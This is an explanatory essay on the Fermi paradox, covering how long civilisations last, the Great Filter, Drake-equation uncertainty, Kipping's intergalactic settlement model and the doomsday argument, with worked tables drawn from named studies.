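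| Habitable planets | Share that produce a civilisation | Upper limit on L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | All | 5,000 years |
| 1 million | 1% | 500,000 years |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 5 billion years |
| 300 million | All | 17 years |
| 10 billion | All | 6 months |

The last two rows show a problem with the optimistic case. With an average lifetime of 17 years and a constant hazard, only about 2% of civilisations would last the 65 years that we have had interstellar radio, and with an average of six months practically none would. It is much more plausible that most habitable planets never produce a civilisation. Big Think concludes that the study rules out civilisations being both common and long-lived, but cannot show how long an average one lasts.

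The calculation also assumes that we would have noticed a second civilisation, though Rahvar and Rouhani accept that we might not have. They calculate that a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would typically need about 200,000 years to get from one civilisation in the galaxy to another. Even in their optimistic case, lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years are therefore consistent with our having detected no other civilisation, and only much longer lifetimes are hard to reconcile with it. With a lifetime of 100,000 years, about 20 civilisations would exist at a time.

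Even an L of 5,000 years would not explain why nobody has settled the galaxy. With a constant hazard, 96% of civilisations would last the 200 years we earlier supposed it might take to build self-sustaining settlements. Rahvar and Rouhani estimate that a ship at a tenth of the speed of light could reach the nearest Earth-like planet in about 3,000 years, and more than half of civilisations would still exist when it arrived. In their optimistic case, a million civilisations arise in five billion years, so hundreds of thousands would have had time to found a colony around another star.

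### How reliable the cause would have to be

Suppose that n civilisations have existed in our galaxy, and each had the same independent chance p of spreading through it. The chance that none did is

(1 − p)^n

For even odds that the galaxy is still unsettled, p must be about 0.69/n, or about 7 in 100,000 if there have been 10,000 past civilisations. The last column of the table shows the constant hazard needed over 200 years for self-destruction alone to keep the success rate that low.

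| Past civilisations | Highest success rate for even odds that none spread | Hazard needed for 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | 1.4% a year |
| 100 | 0.7% | 2.5% a year |
| 10,000 | 7 in 100,000 | 4.8% a year |
| 1 million | 7 in 10 million | 7.1% a year |

If there have been ten civilisations, the hazard is within Hellman and von Hoerner's range for the chance of nuclear war, although they did not assume that every war would end a civilisation. With 10,000, the hazard is more than twice Alfano's highest estimate for nuclear war, and every civilisation would have to face it. If 99% of them destroyed themselves, about 100 would still be left, so self-destruction would do little to explain why we see none, as Sandberg, Drexler and Ord point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018).

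Other obstacles could also help explain the empty sky. With the 50% chances we assumed earlier for being able to travel, choosing to go and taking hold, only one survivor in eight would spread. Self-destruction would still have to stop nearly all civilisations, sparing only about 55 in 100,000. If each of those three chances were 1%, only one survivor in a million would spread, and the galaxy would probably be unsettled even if none of the 10,000 civilisations had destroyed itself.

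The need for reliability does not rule out a universal trap, such as a deadly technology that the laws of physics make easy to build. It does mean that we have to compare a trap with the other explanations. Suppose we start with these odds:

- a 5% chance that there have been 10,000 civilisations and a trap kills them all;
- a 30% chance that civilisations hardly ever arise;
- a 65% chance that there have been 10,000 civilisations, each with a 1% chance of spreading.

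In the last case, the chance of an unsettled galaxy is less than one in 10^43, so we can discard that case. The chance of a trap rises from 5% to 14%, and the chance that civilisations are rare rises from 30% to 86%. The empty sky makes both explanations nearly three times as likely, so any reason to prefer one to the other has to come from what we know about biology and technology.

### The case that civilisations are rare

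The rarity of life can explain the absence of settlers without any assumption about how aliens behave. If life begins only through an extraordinary chemical accident, it is unlikely to begin on any given planet. For self-destruction to explain the absence, nearly all civilisations would have to destroy themselves, despite having different histories, institutions and bodies, and even though many might see the danger coming.

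The fact that intelligent life arose on a planet as ordinary as ours does not show that it is common, because anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence arose, whether that happens on most suitable planets or on one in a million billion. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect. He looks for the difficult steps towards intelligent life among those that happened only once and took a very long time. Complex cells are a good candidate, because they evolved about 1.8 billion years after simple ones and, as far as we know, only once. Eyes and wings evolved several times, so they are poor candidates.

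#### Ranges instead of best guesses

Sandberg and colleagues argue that the empty sky seems surprising mainly because people put single best guesses into the Drake equation. In their example, the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2.

If we use the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine factors, the chance of a civilisation is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it is empty is almost zero. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. A few low values are enough to make the product tiny, and using only the midpoints ignores that possibility.

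They then did the same with published estimates for the terms of the Drake equation, repeatedly drawing a value for each term at random and multiplying the values together. N, the expected number of civilisations in our galaxy, had an average of 53 million and a median of 100. But N was below one in 30% of cases, which they take to mean that we are probably alone in the galaxy at present.

Finally, they used ranges they thought reflected current science. Most of the uncertainty is about the origin of life, for which their range spans many tens of orders of magnitude. They centred it on an average of one origin per habitable planet, which favours a crowded galaxy. They let L vary from 100 years to 10 billion. The average N was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. Before they took the empty sky into account, this gave a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are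 alone in the observable universe.

Even with the most optimistic published values for every term except the origin of life, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is 41%.

#### Is the range too wide?

The weakest part of the argument is that nobody has measured how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues partly justify their wide range with calculations about proteins, long chains that must fold into the right shape. A protein that tried shapes at random would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to find the right one, and if life began by a similar random search, it would be fantastically rare. But real proteins fold quickly because evolution has produced chains that guide themselves into shape, so a random-search calculation can badly exaggerate the difficulty. Sandberg and colleagues reply that some other process would have had to provide the shortcut before evolution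 began, and nobody knows of one.

Rahvar and Rouhani, by contrast, treat life as practically certain on a habitable planet, because it appeared on Earth soon after the crust cooled. But one early start is weak evidence, because on a planet where life began late, intelligent observers might not have had time to evolve.

*Where is everybody?* (Claude, 2026) shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions made. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, simulated two million universes and compared them with the timing of life on Earth and with searches for settlers, signals and energy use in other galaxies. This comparison reduced the chance that someone had obviously settled the Milky Way from 36% to less than 1%, while the proportions between the other explanations barely changed. The chance that we are alone in the galaxy, with nobody on the way from another one, rose from 47% to 73%. Under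 the assumptions behind other well-known views, that chance ranged from 13% to 94%. For someone sure that life starts easily, the most likely explanation was that civilisations arise but never leave home.

### Why silence is weaker evidence than the lack of settlers

A search for signals can only find civilisations whose signals are passing Earth during the search. According to Centauri Dreams' *Technosignatures and the Age of Civilizations* (2021), Balbi and Ćirković calculated that the share of all past technosignatures (signs of technology) we can detect now is the length of time they last divided by the age of the galaxy. If they last 5,000 years and the galaxy is 10 billion years old, the share is one in two million. With 10,000 past civilisations, even a perfect search of the whole galaxy would have only about a 0.5% chance of finding one.

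Rahvar and Rouhani argue that signals give us a complete record of the galaxy's past 100,000 years, because light takes that long to cross it. This overstates what we can detect, because at any given time we receive only the signals that left each star at one moment in its past. If a civilisation 20,000 light years away broadcast for 5,000 years, its signals would pass Earth for 5,000 years, and we would miss them if they had finished passing before anyone built a radio telescope.

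#### Spahn and Teufl's contact model

In November 2026, Spahn and Teufl calculated how likely we were to have received a signal so far. In their model, each habitable planet moves between four stages, and can fall back to an earlier one: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "space age", when it can send and receive signals. We make contact if a planet within 500 light years was in its space age at the right time for its signals to arrive during the 65 years we have been able to detect them.

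They ran the model with 100,000 random combinations of inputs for each assumed share of stars with a habitable planet. The table gives upper limits on the median chance of contact. On an Earth-like timeline, a planet takes roughly 4.5 billion years to reach its space age, which lasts 100 to 10,000 years on average.

| Share of stars with a habitable planet | All timelines | Earth-like timelines |
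|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 42% | 5.4% |
| 10% to 60% combined | 21% | 3.4% |

If Earth's history is typical, we should expect silence after 65 years, even with many habitable planets nearby. At a 3.4% chance of contact, we would hear nothing 96.6% of the time, so the silence gives us little information about how long civilisations last.

These medians describe the combinations that Spahn and Teufl chose to try, and some plausible combinations give very different results. In one example, space ages last 1,000 years on average and the upper limit on the chance of contact is 27%. When they reduced the chance of intelligent life dying out before its space age or at the end of it from 10% to 1%, the upper limit rose to 100%, because a planet could then lose and regain its technology many times, giving us many more chances to hear from it. Shortening the space ages to 100 years then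 lowered the limit to 43%.

The 500-light-year range is generous because it assumes that every civilisation constantly sends strong signals in all directions. If their signals were like ours, the range would be under 10 light years and the chance of contact below 0.1%. However, the model leaves out space ages that last longer than 10,000 years on average, so it cannot show whether we would have missed much longer-lived civilisations. It also leaves out interstellar travel.

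#### What the lack of settlers adds

Settlement leaves a more lasting record than signals do. If a civilisation had filled the galaxy a billion years ago and its settlements had survived, they would be here now. The absence of settlers is therefore evidence about every civilisation that had time to reach us, including those that arose long before humans.

Sandberg and colleagues calculated how several kinds of evidence change their results.

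| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 1 million years |
| No civilisation found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 860,000 years |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 450,000 years |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 900,000 years |
| No settlers have ever reached us | 99.6% | 85% | 1 million years |

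Failed searches for signals barely change the probability that we are alone, but the absence of settlers makes it almost certain that we are. None of the evidence lowers the median estimate of L by much more than half. The estimated frequency of life falls far more, by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, because it was already so uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the empty sky is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

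The last row needs some caution because the formula in their main text treats every civilisation that has arisen as a settler, so early deaths cannot explain the lack of settlers under that formula. Their broader conclusion doesn't rest on that row alone, but it requires great uncertainty about the past. They calculate that it could fail if the early terms of the Drake equation were uncertain by less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life on Mars that arose independently could remove much of that uncertainty, and the empty sky would then be a more serious warning about the future, as Bostrom feared.

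The lack of settlers is also harder to establish than it sounds. Haqq-Misra and Baum note that slowly growing civilisations might not have reached us yet, and Hanson accepts that a small colony in the asteroid belt would be hard to detect. Civilisations might also have agreed to hide and leave us alone, which is known as the zoo hypothesis. Hanson objects that they would have to stop every dissenter for a very long time, when a dissenter using the energy of a single star could send an intermittent signal detectable across the universe.

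### Extending the argument to other galaxies

Astronomers often call the argument from the absence of alien settlers the Hart-Tipler argument. According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), Hart's 1975 version seems to have been the first in print. In 1980, Tipler extended the argument from living colonists to intelligent self-copying machines and concluded that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the universe.

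In 1975, David Viewing also argued from the absence of visitors, but he thought we should search for both probes and signals. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues describe Sagan and Newman's reply to Tipler, that self-copying probes would be so dangerous and hard to control that nobody would build them. Their argument again requires every civilisation to make the same choice.

If settlers can cross between galaxies, even one civilisation per galaxy may be too many to fit the empty sky we see. Hanson noted in 1998 that we would still have to explain why nobody had arrived from another galaxy. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) likewise argues that our existence limits how often expanding civilisations can appear.

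Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculates the limit with a deliberately simple model. After a starting date, every galaxy has the same small chance per year of launching something that spreads by itself, such as self-copying probes. It travels outwards in all directions at a fixed speed while the universe expands, and permanently changes every galaxy it reaches so that species like ours can no longer arise there. If X is the average number of launches that could have affected a given galaxy by now, the share of galaxies changed is

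1 − exp(−X)

Half of all galaxies are changed when X is 0.69, and 99.9% when X is 6.9. Going from a half-filled universe to an almost full one therefore takes only ten times as many launches.

The starting date depends on how early a civilisation could arise. Kipping's cautious choice is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows 2.8 billion years for rocky planets to form and 4.5 billion for evolution at Earth's pace. A less cautious choice is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. The last column of the table shows what the results mean if each galaxy has produced 10,000 civilisations.

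| Speed | Earliest launch after the Big Bang | Launches that fill half the universe by now | Share of civilisations that launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies | 1 in 2.4 billion |
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies | 1 in 10 billion |
| Almost light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies | 1 in 10 trillion |

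If civilisations are common, whatever stops them must be far more reliable than it would need to be to explain our own galaxy alone. The figure for our galaxy is 7 successes in 100,000, but a success rate of one in ten billion would be enough for civilisations to fill half the universe if they spread at a tenth of the speed of light.

These numbers assume that the probes never break down, stop spreading or meet an obstacle they can't cross. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe would take about 25 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Kipping accepts that the model is extremely simple and offers it as a baseline for more detailed ones.

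Kipping also discusses the more basic objection that, if nobody like us can arise in a changed galaxy, we were bound to find ourselves in an unchanged one, even if 99.9% of the universe had been filled. Our existence alone may therefore be weak evidence of how often launches happen. Other galaxies provide a separate test if settlers make visible changes. Sandberg and colleagues cite a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none with more than 85% of its starlight in use. If that sample is typical, fewer than about 3 galaxies in 100,000 can have that much of their starlight in use. But the survey would have missed settlers who used less energy, and light from the most distant galaxies left them billions of years ago, so we can't see what has happened there since.

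The calculation is also a problem for the rarity view. If interstellar settlers usually go on to other galaxies, civilisations would have to be millions of times rarer than one per galaxy. For self-destruction to explain the absence of visitors instead, it would have to end almost every civilisation across millions of galaxies. But if travel between galaxies is impossible, that alone would explain why no visitors have arrived from other galaxies, and every civilisation there could still be alive.

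## What our early place in history says about survival

Around 100 billion people have been born so far. If humanity settles the galaxy, there will probably be many trillions more, and everyone alive today will have been among the very first humans. If humanity dies out within a few centuries, we will have lived at a fairly ordinary point in its history. According to the doomsday argument, our early place in history is evidence that humanity will not last long enough to settle the galaxy. Unlike the Great Filter argument, it doesn't depend on what astronomers see.

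The cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but did not publish it, according to Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* (2002). The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, points out that roughly 10% of all humans so far are alive now. But if people colonise the galaxy, we could easily be among the earliest 0.001%.

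### A worked example

Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and that the two totals are equally likely. The first 100 billion people would be half of everyone under the smaller total, but only 1 in 2,000 under the larger. If we can think of ourselves as a random pick from everyone who will ever live, our place among the first 100 billion is 1,000 times as likely under the smaller total, which raises the chance of that total from 50% to 99.9%.

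The same reasoning is uncontroversial for balls in an urn. Bostrom imagines two urns, one with ten numbered balls and the other with a million. If you draw ball number 7 from one of them without knowing which, that urn almost certainly holds ten balls. The dispute is about whether we resemble a ball drawn at random. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought we do not. In *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, Carter takes Dyson to mean that we can assign a probability only to the place we actually occupy, and replies that this draws an artificial line between ourselves and other people like us.

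The result also depends on the starting odds. A 5% starting chance of the smaller total would rise to 98%, but a starting chance of 1 in 100,000 would rise only to about 1%. Leslie accepts this and presents the argument as a reason to take threats more seriously, not as proof that the end is near. Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, puts our chance of colonising the whole galaxy at about one in a billion, because colonising it would multiply the population by about a billion. Bostrom objects that Gott leaves out everything else we know about our prospects.

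The argument also concerns the number of future births, not the number of years. *Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson, 2016) uses the present rate of about 140 million births a year. At that rate, another 100 billion births would take about 700 years, but at a million births a year they would take 100,000 years. Carter accepts a long, gradual decline in population as an alternative to catastrophe, and Simpson notes that people who lived much longer could have far fewer children. So even if the argument is sound, a small population could last a very long time.

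### Applying the argument to all civilisations

In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) consider a universe with many civilisations. Some die out early, while others spread and end up with R times as many people, where R is large. Every civilisation has the same number of early people, so being early doesn't tell us which kind we live in, and the original argument fails.

It returns in a weaker form, because our early place still tells us something about the mix. If f is the fraction of civilisations that become large, the chance that a randomly chosen person is an early one is

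1/(1 + f × (R − 1))

If R is one million, early people make up about 1 in 100,000 of all people when a tenth of civilisations become large, and about half when only one in a million does. Our being early is therefore evidence for a low f, and if few civilisations become large, ours probably won't either.

Gerig and colleagues first assume that f is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, which gives us a 50% chance of success before we consider our early place in history. They multiply the starting probability of each value of f by the formula above, rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and take the average value of f. This lowers our chance of success to about 1/ln R, or 7% for an R of one million. They then suppose that a civilisation must survive several independent threats, and make the same assumption about the fraction that survives each one.

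| Number of threats | Chance of becoming large before the update | After it, if R is 1 million | After it, if R is 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.2% | 0.07% |

They conclude that the fraction of civilisations that become large is unlikely to exceed a few per cent. This is not a firm limit for a single threat, because an R of one million still leaves a 22% chance that the fraction is above 5%. With three threats, a limit of a few per cent is too high.

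The answer also depends heavily on how likely we think civilisations are to face many threats. Suppose that half of civilisations survive each threat, that we expect about three threats, and that our starting chance of success is about 40%. If the probability of facing many more threats falls off as steeply as a bell curve, the updated chance is about 2%. If each number of threats is three-quarters as probable as the number before it, and R is one billion, the updated chance is about 4 in a million. The update gives great weight to worlds where hardly any civilisation succeeds, so even a small starting probability of such worlds can largely determine the result.

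If every civilisation shares the same fate, the original argument applies in full. With even starting odds and an R of one million, our chance of success would be one in a million. Such a universal trap would also explain why we see no other civilisations. A success rate of a few per cent would explain this only if very few civilisations had ever arisen.

### Simpson's estimate of the yearly risk

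Simpson compares planets to urns that hold different numbers of balls. Each ball carries a number that shows when it went into its urn. Someone mixes all the balls together and draws one, and its number is a clue to how many balls its urn held. He assumes that the populations of civilisations follow a power law, with many small ones and a few enormous ones. If r people have been born on our planet so far, the chance that at least B more will be born is

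r/(r + B)

If r is 100 billion, there is an even chance of at least another 100 billion births, which would take about 700 years at the present birth rate. After allowing for uncertainty in r, Simpson estimates a 13% chance that humanity does not survive the 21st century, equivalent to an extinction risk of roughly 0.2% a year.

The 0.2% annual risk applies only to the near future. If it stayed constant, the chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million. Simpson's formula gives a chance of about 7% if the birth rate stays the same, because the estimated risk falls as more people are born.

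The figure is close to Ord's 0.18% a year but doesn't confirm it, because Simpson's calculation uses no information about weapons, pathogens or AI. If the number of births each year halved, his estimate of the yearly risk would halve too, even if the dangers had not changed.

### Whom should we count?

In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) imagines a coin toss that creates either ten humans, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. If chimpanzees don't count as observers, a human who knows the set-up learns nothing about the coin from being human. If they do count, the human should be 99% sure that there are no chimpanzees. The answer therefore depends on how well chimpanzees can think, which is odd because the person already knows that they are not a chimpanzee.

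*The Noonday Argument* (2021) reports that some critics would count only a much narrower group. It also warns that applying the argument to yourself can lead to solipsism. If a smaller population always makes your own existence more typical, the best-supported theory is that nobody else exists.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that the problem is only apparent. We can apply the argument to *Homo sapiens*, to the genus *Homo* or to all mammals, and each version gives an estimate for that group. A larger group has more past members, so we should expect it to have more future ones. The estimates need not conflict, because a genus can outlast one of its species.

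Simpson makes a similar point with geography. The number of people born south of you is a reasonable guide to the number born north of you, whether you count people in your country or in the whole world. But he warns against choosing a group because it began at a recent landmark, such as the invention of nuclear weapons. There are always recent landmarks, and we can't see the ones just ahead.

Despite these replies, the choice of group still matters for predicting the future of civilisation. If we count only *Homo sapiens*, a small total could mean that machines or a new species will replace us. Human civilisation would then continue, by Baum and colleagues' definition.

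### Does our existence favour a larger population?

Another objection would cancel the effect. A larger population gives you more chances to exist, so your existence may be evidence for a larger total. Philosophers call this the self-indication assumption. In the worked example, your existence would favour 200 trillion people over 200 billion by 1,000 to 1. Your early place would favour the smaller total by the same factor, so the odds would return to 50:50.

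Olum defends the assumption with another coin toss. An experimenter tosses a coin, then picks ten people at random from a large pool if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. If she picks you, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. If you then learn that your room is one of the first ten, the odds return to 50:50. Learning your room number would make heads 99% likely only if she had promised to include you whichever way the coin landed. Olum argues that nobody had a guaranteed place in the universe, so the doomsday argument fails.

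He also points out that accepting the doomsday argument has a strange consequence. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage but leave survivors. If people firmly committed to settling space after an explosion, and not otherwise, an explosion would lead to a huge future population and make us unusually early. By the argument's logic, their plan would make the explosion unlikely, even if the star had already exploded and its light had not yet reached us.

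Under the self-indication assumption, a philosopher could declare one theory of the universe a trillion times as likely as another, without doing any experiment, because it predicts a trillion times as many observers. Olum is willing to accept this strange consequence if the theories start out equally plausible, but suggests that theories with enormous populations may deserve lower starting odds. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, rejects the assumption as a way out of the doomsday argument.

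Brewer and colleagues avoid the philosopher's conclusion by multiplying the chance that a particular person exists by the chance of picking that person from everyone who exists. The doomsday effect remains, because only one person can have your exact place in the order of births, however many people come later. They regard the effect as mild, and strong evidence about the future could outweigh it.

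#### Simpson's answer

Simpson accepts that our existence may favour a larger total number of observers, but argues that this gives no information about the size of our own civilisation. A large total could come from a few enormous civilisations or from many small ones. Suppose a million people live in either 1,000 civilisations of 1,000 people or ten civilisations of 100,000. In the first case, a thousand people are the twentieth born in their civilisation, but in the second only ten are. Being twentieth therefore favours the first case by 100 to 1.

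This answer depends on holding the total population fixed, so that there are more civilisations if each is smaller. If there are 1,000 civilisations in both cases, 1,000 people are the twentieth member of their civilisation whether each civilisation ends up with 1,000 members or 100,000, and the self-indication assumption cancels the effect again. Holding the number of civilisations fixed seems more natural, because the number of planets where civilisations begin shouldn't depend on how large they later become. Gerig and colleagues agree that the assumption would cancel their result, but disagree among themselves about whether to accept the assumption.

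### Gott's rule

Gott based his version on a general rule for predicting how long things last. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. He had no reason to think that he had come at a special time, so there was a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the wall's life. In that case, it would stand for another third of its current age to three times its current age, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

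A 95% chance of being right requires a wider range, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. The first two rows of the table are Gott's own predictions from the 1990s. The third applies his rule to our 65 years of interstellar radio.

| What the rule predicts | Age | 95% range for the time left |
|---|---|---|
| Human species | 200,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years |
| Human spaceflight | 32 years | 10 months to 1,248 years |
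| Interstellar radio | 65 years | 1.7 to 2,500 years |

*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports several tests of the rule. Of 44 New York plays and musicals running in May 1993, 40 had closed, all within the predicted range. The rule was also right for 295 of 312 world leaders.

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that these successes don't justify using the rule for a single thing whose age we know. In 1999 Caves found six dogs older than ten and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Under the rule, each dog had a 50% chance of reaching that age, and Caves offered odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008.

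Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24 dogs on Caves's list, but not to the oldest ones. This is correct but supports Caves's point, because a rule can work well on average for a mixed group and badly for its oldest members. Caves concludes that Gott's rule is reasonable only when we cannot identify a typical lifespan or any other relevant timescale. Olum found that Broadway shows with long runs nearly meet this condition, which helps explain Gott's success with them.

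Gott thinks the rule is most useful for cases like the human species, because we have no data on the lifespans of other intelligent species. Olum answers that the length of our past is almost irrelevant to dangers that arose only when we became able to destroy ourselves. He expects either an early end or a very long future in the galaxy, with little chance of anything in between. Gott's smooth curve doesn't fit that pattern.

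### How long detectable technology lasts

In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) apply a similar idea to signals from other civilisations. Lindy's law holds that the longer a technology has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. They assume that the number of signals lasting a time L is proportional to 1/L^α, so a higher α makes long-lived signals rarer. Gott's rule corresponds to an α of 2, and α is 3 if a signal's expected remaining time equals its present age.

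They expect α to be above 1 because a transmitter that runs longer needs more energy and maintenance. This reasoning doesn't cover abandoned structures or other traces that last without upkeep.

A long-lived signal is more likely to be passing Earth at any moment, so the signals we detect should last longer than average. The table assumes that signals last between one year and a billion years and have started at a steady rate throughout the galaxy's history.

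| α | 95% of all signals last less than | 95% of detected signals last less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 million years | 950 million years |
| 2 | 20 years | 350 million years |
| 3 | 4.5 years | 20 years |

Balbi and Grimaldi show that if α is well above 2, the first civilisation we detect need not have had its technology for much longer than we have, contrary to what astronomers often expect. But the very short times in the last row depend on the assumed minimum of one year. With a minimum of 100 years, the 20-year figure would become 2,000 years.

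If α is above about 2, we should expect to detect a signal now only if roughly 10 billion have started during the galaxy's history. That is about one a year, the rate at which the Green Bank group guessed new civilisations appear. If α is 1 or less, a few signals would be enough.

Our prospects of staying detectable depend heavily on α, which nobody has measured for any civilisation's signals. A radio technology that has lasted 65 years has about a 1 in 155 chance of lasting another 10,000 years if α is 2, and about a 1 in 24,000 chance if α is 3.
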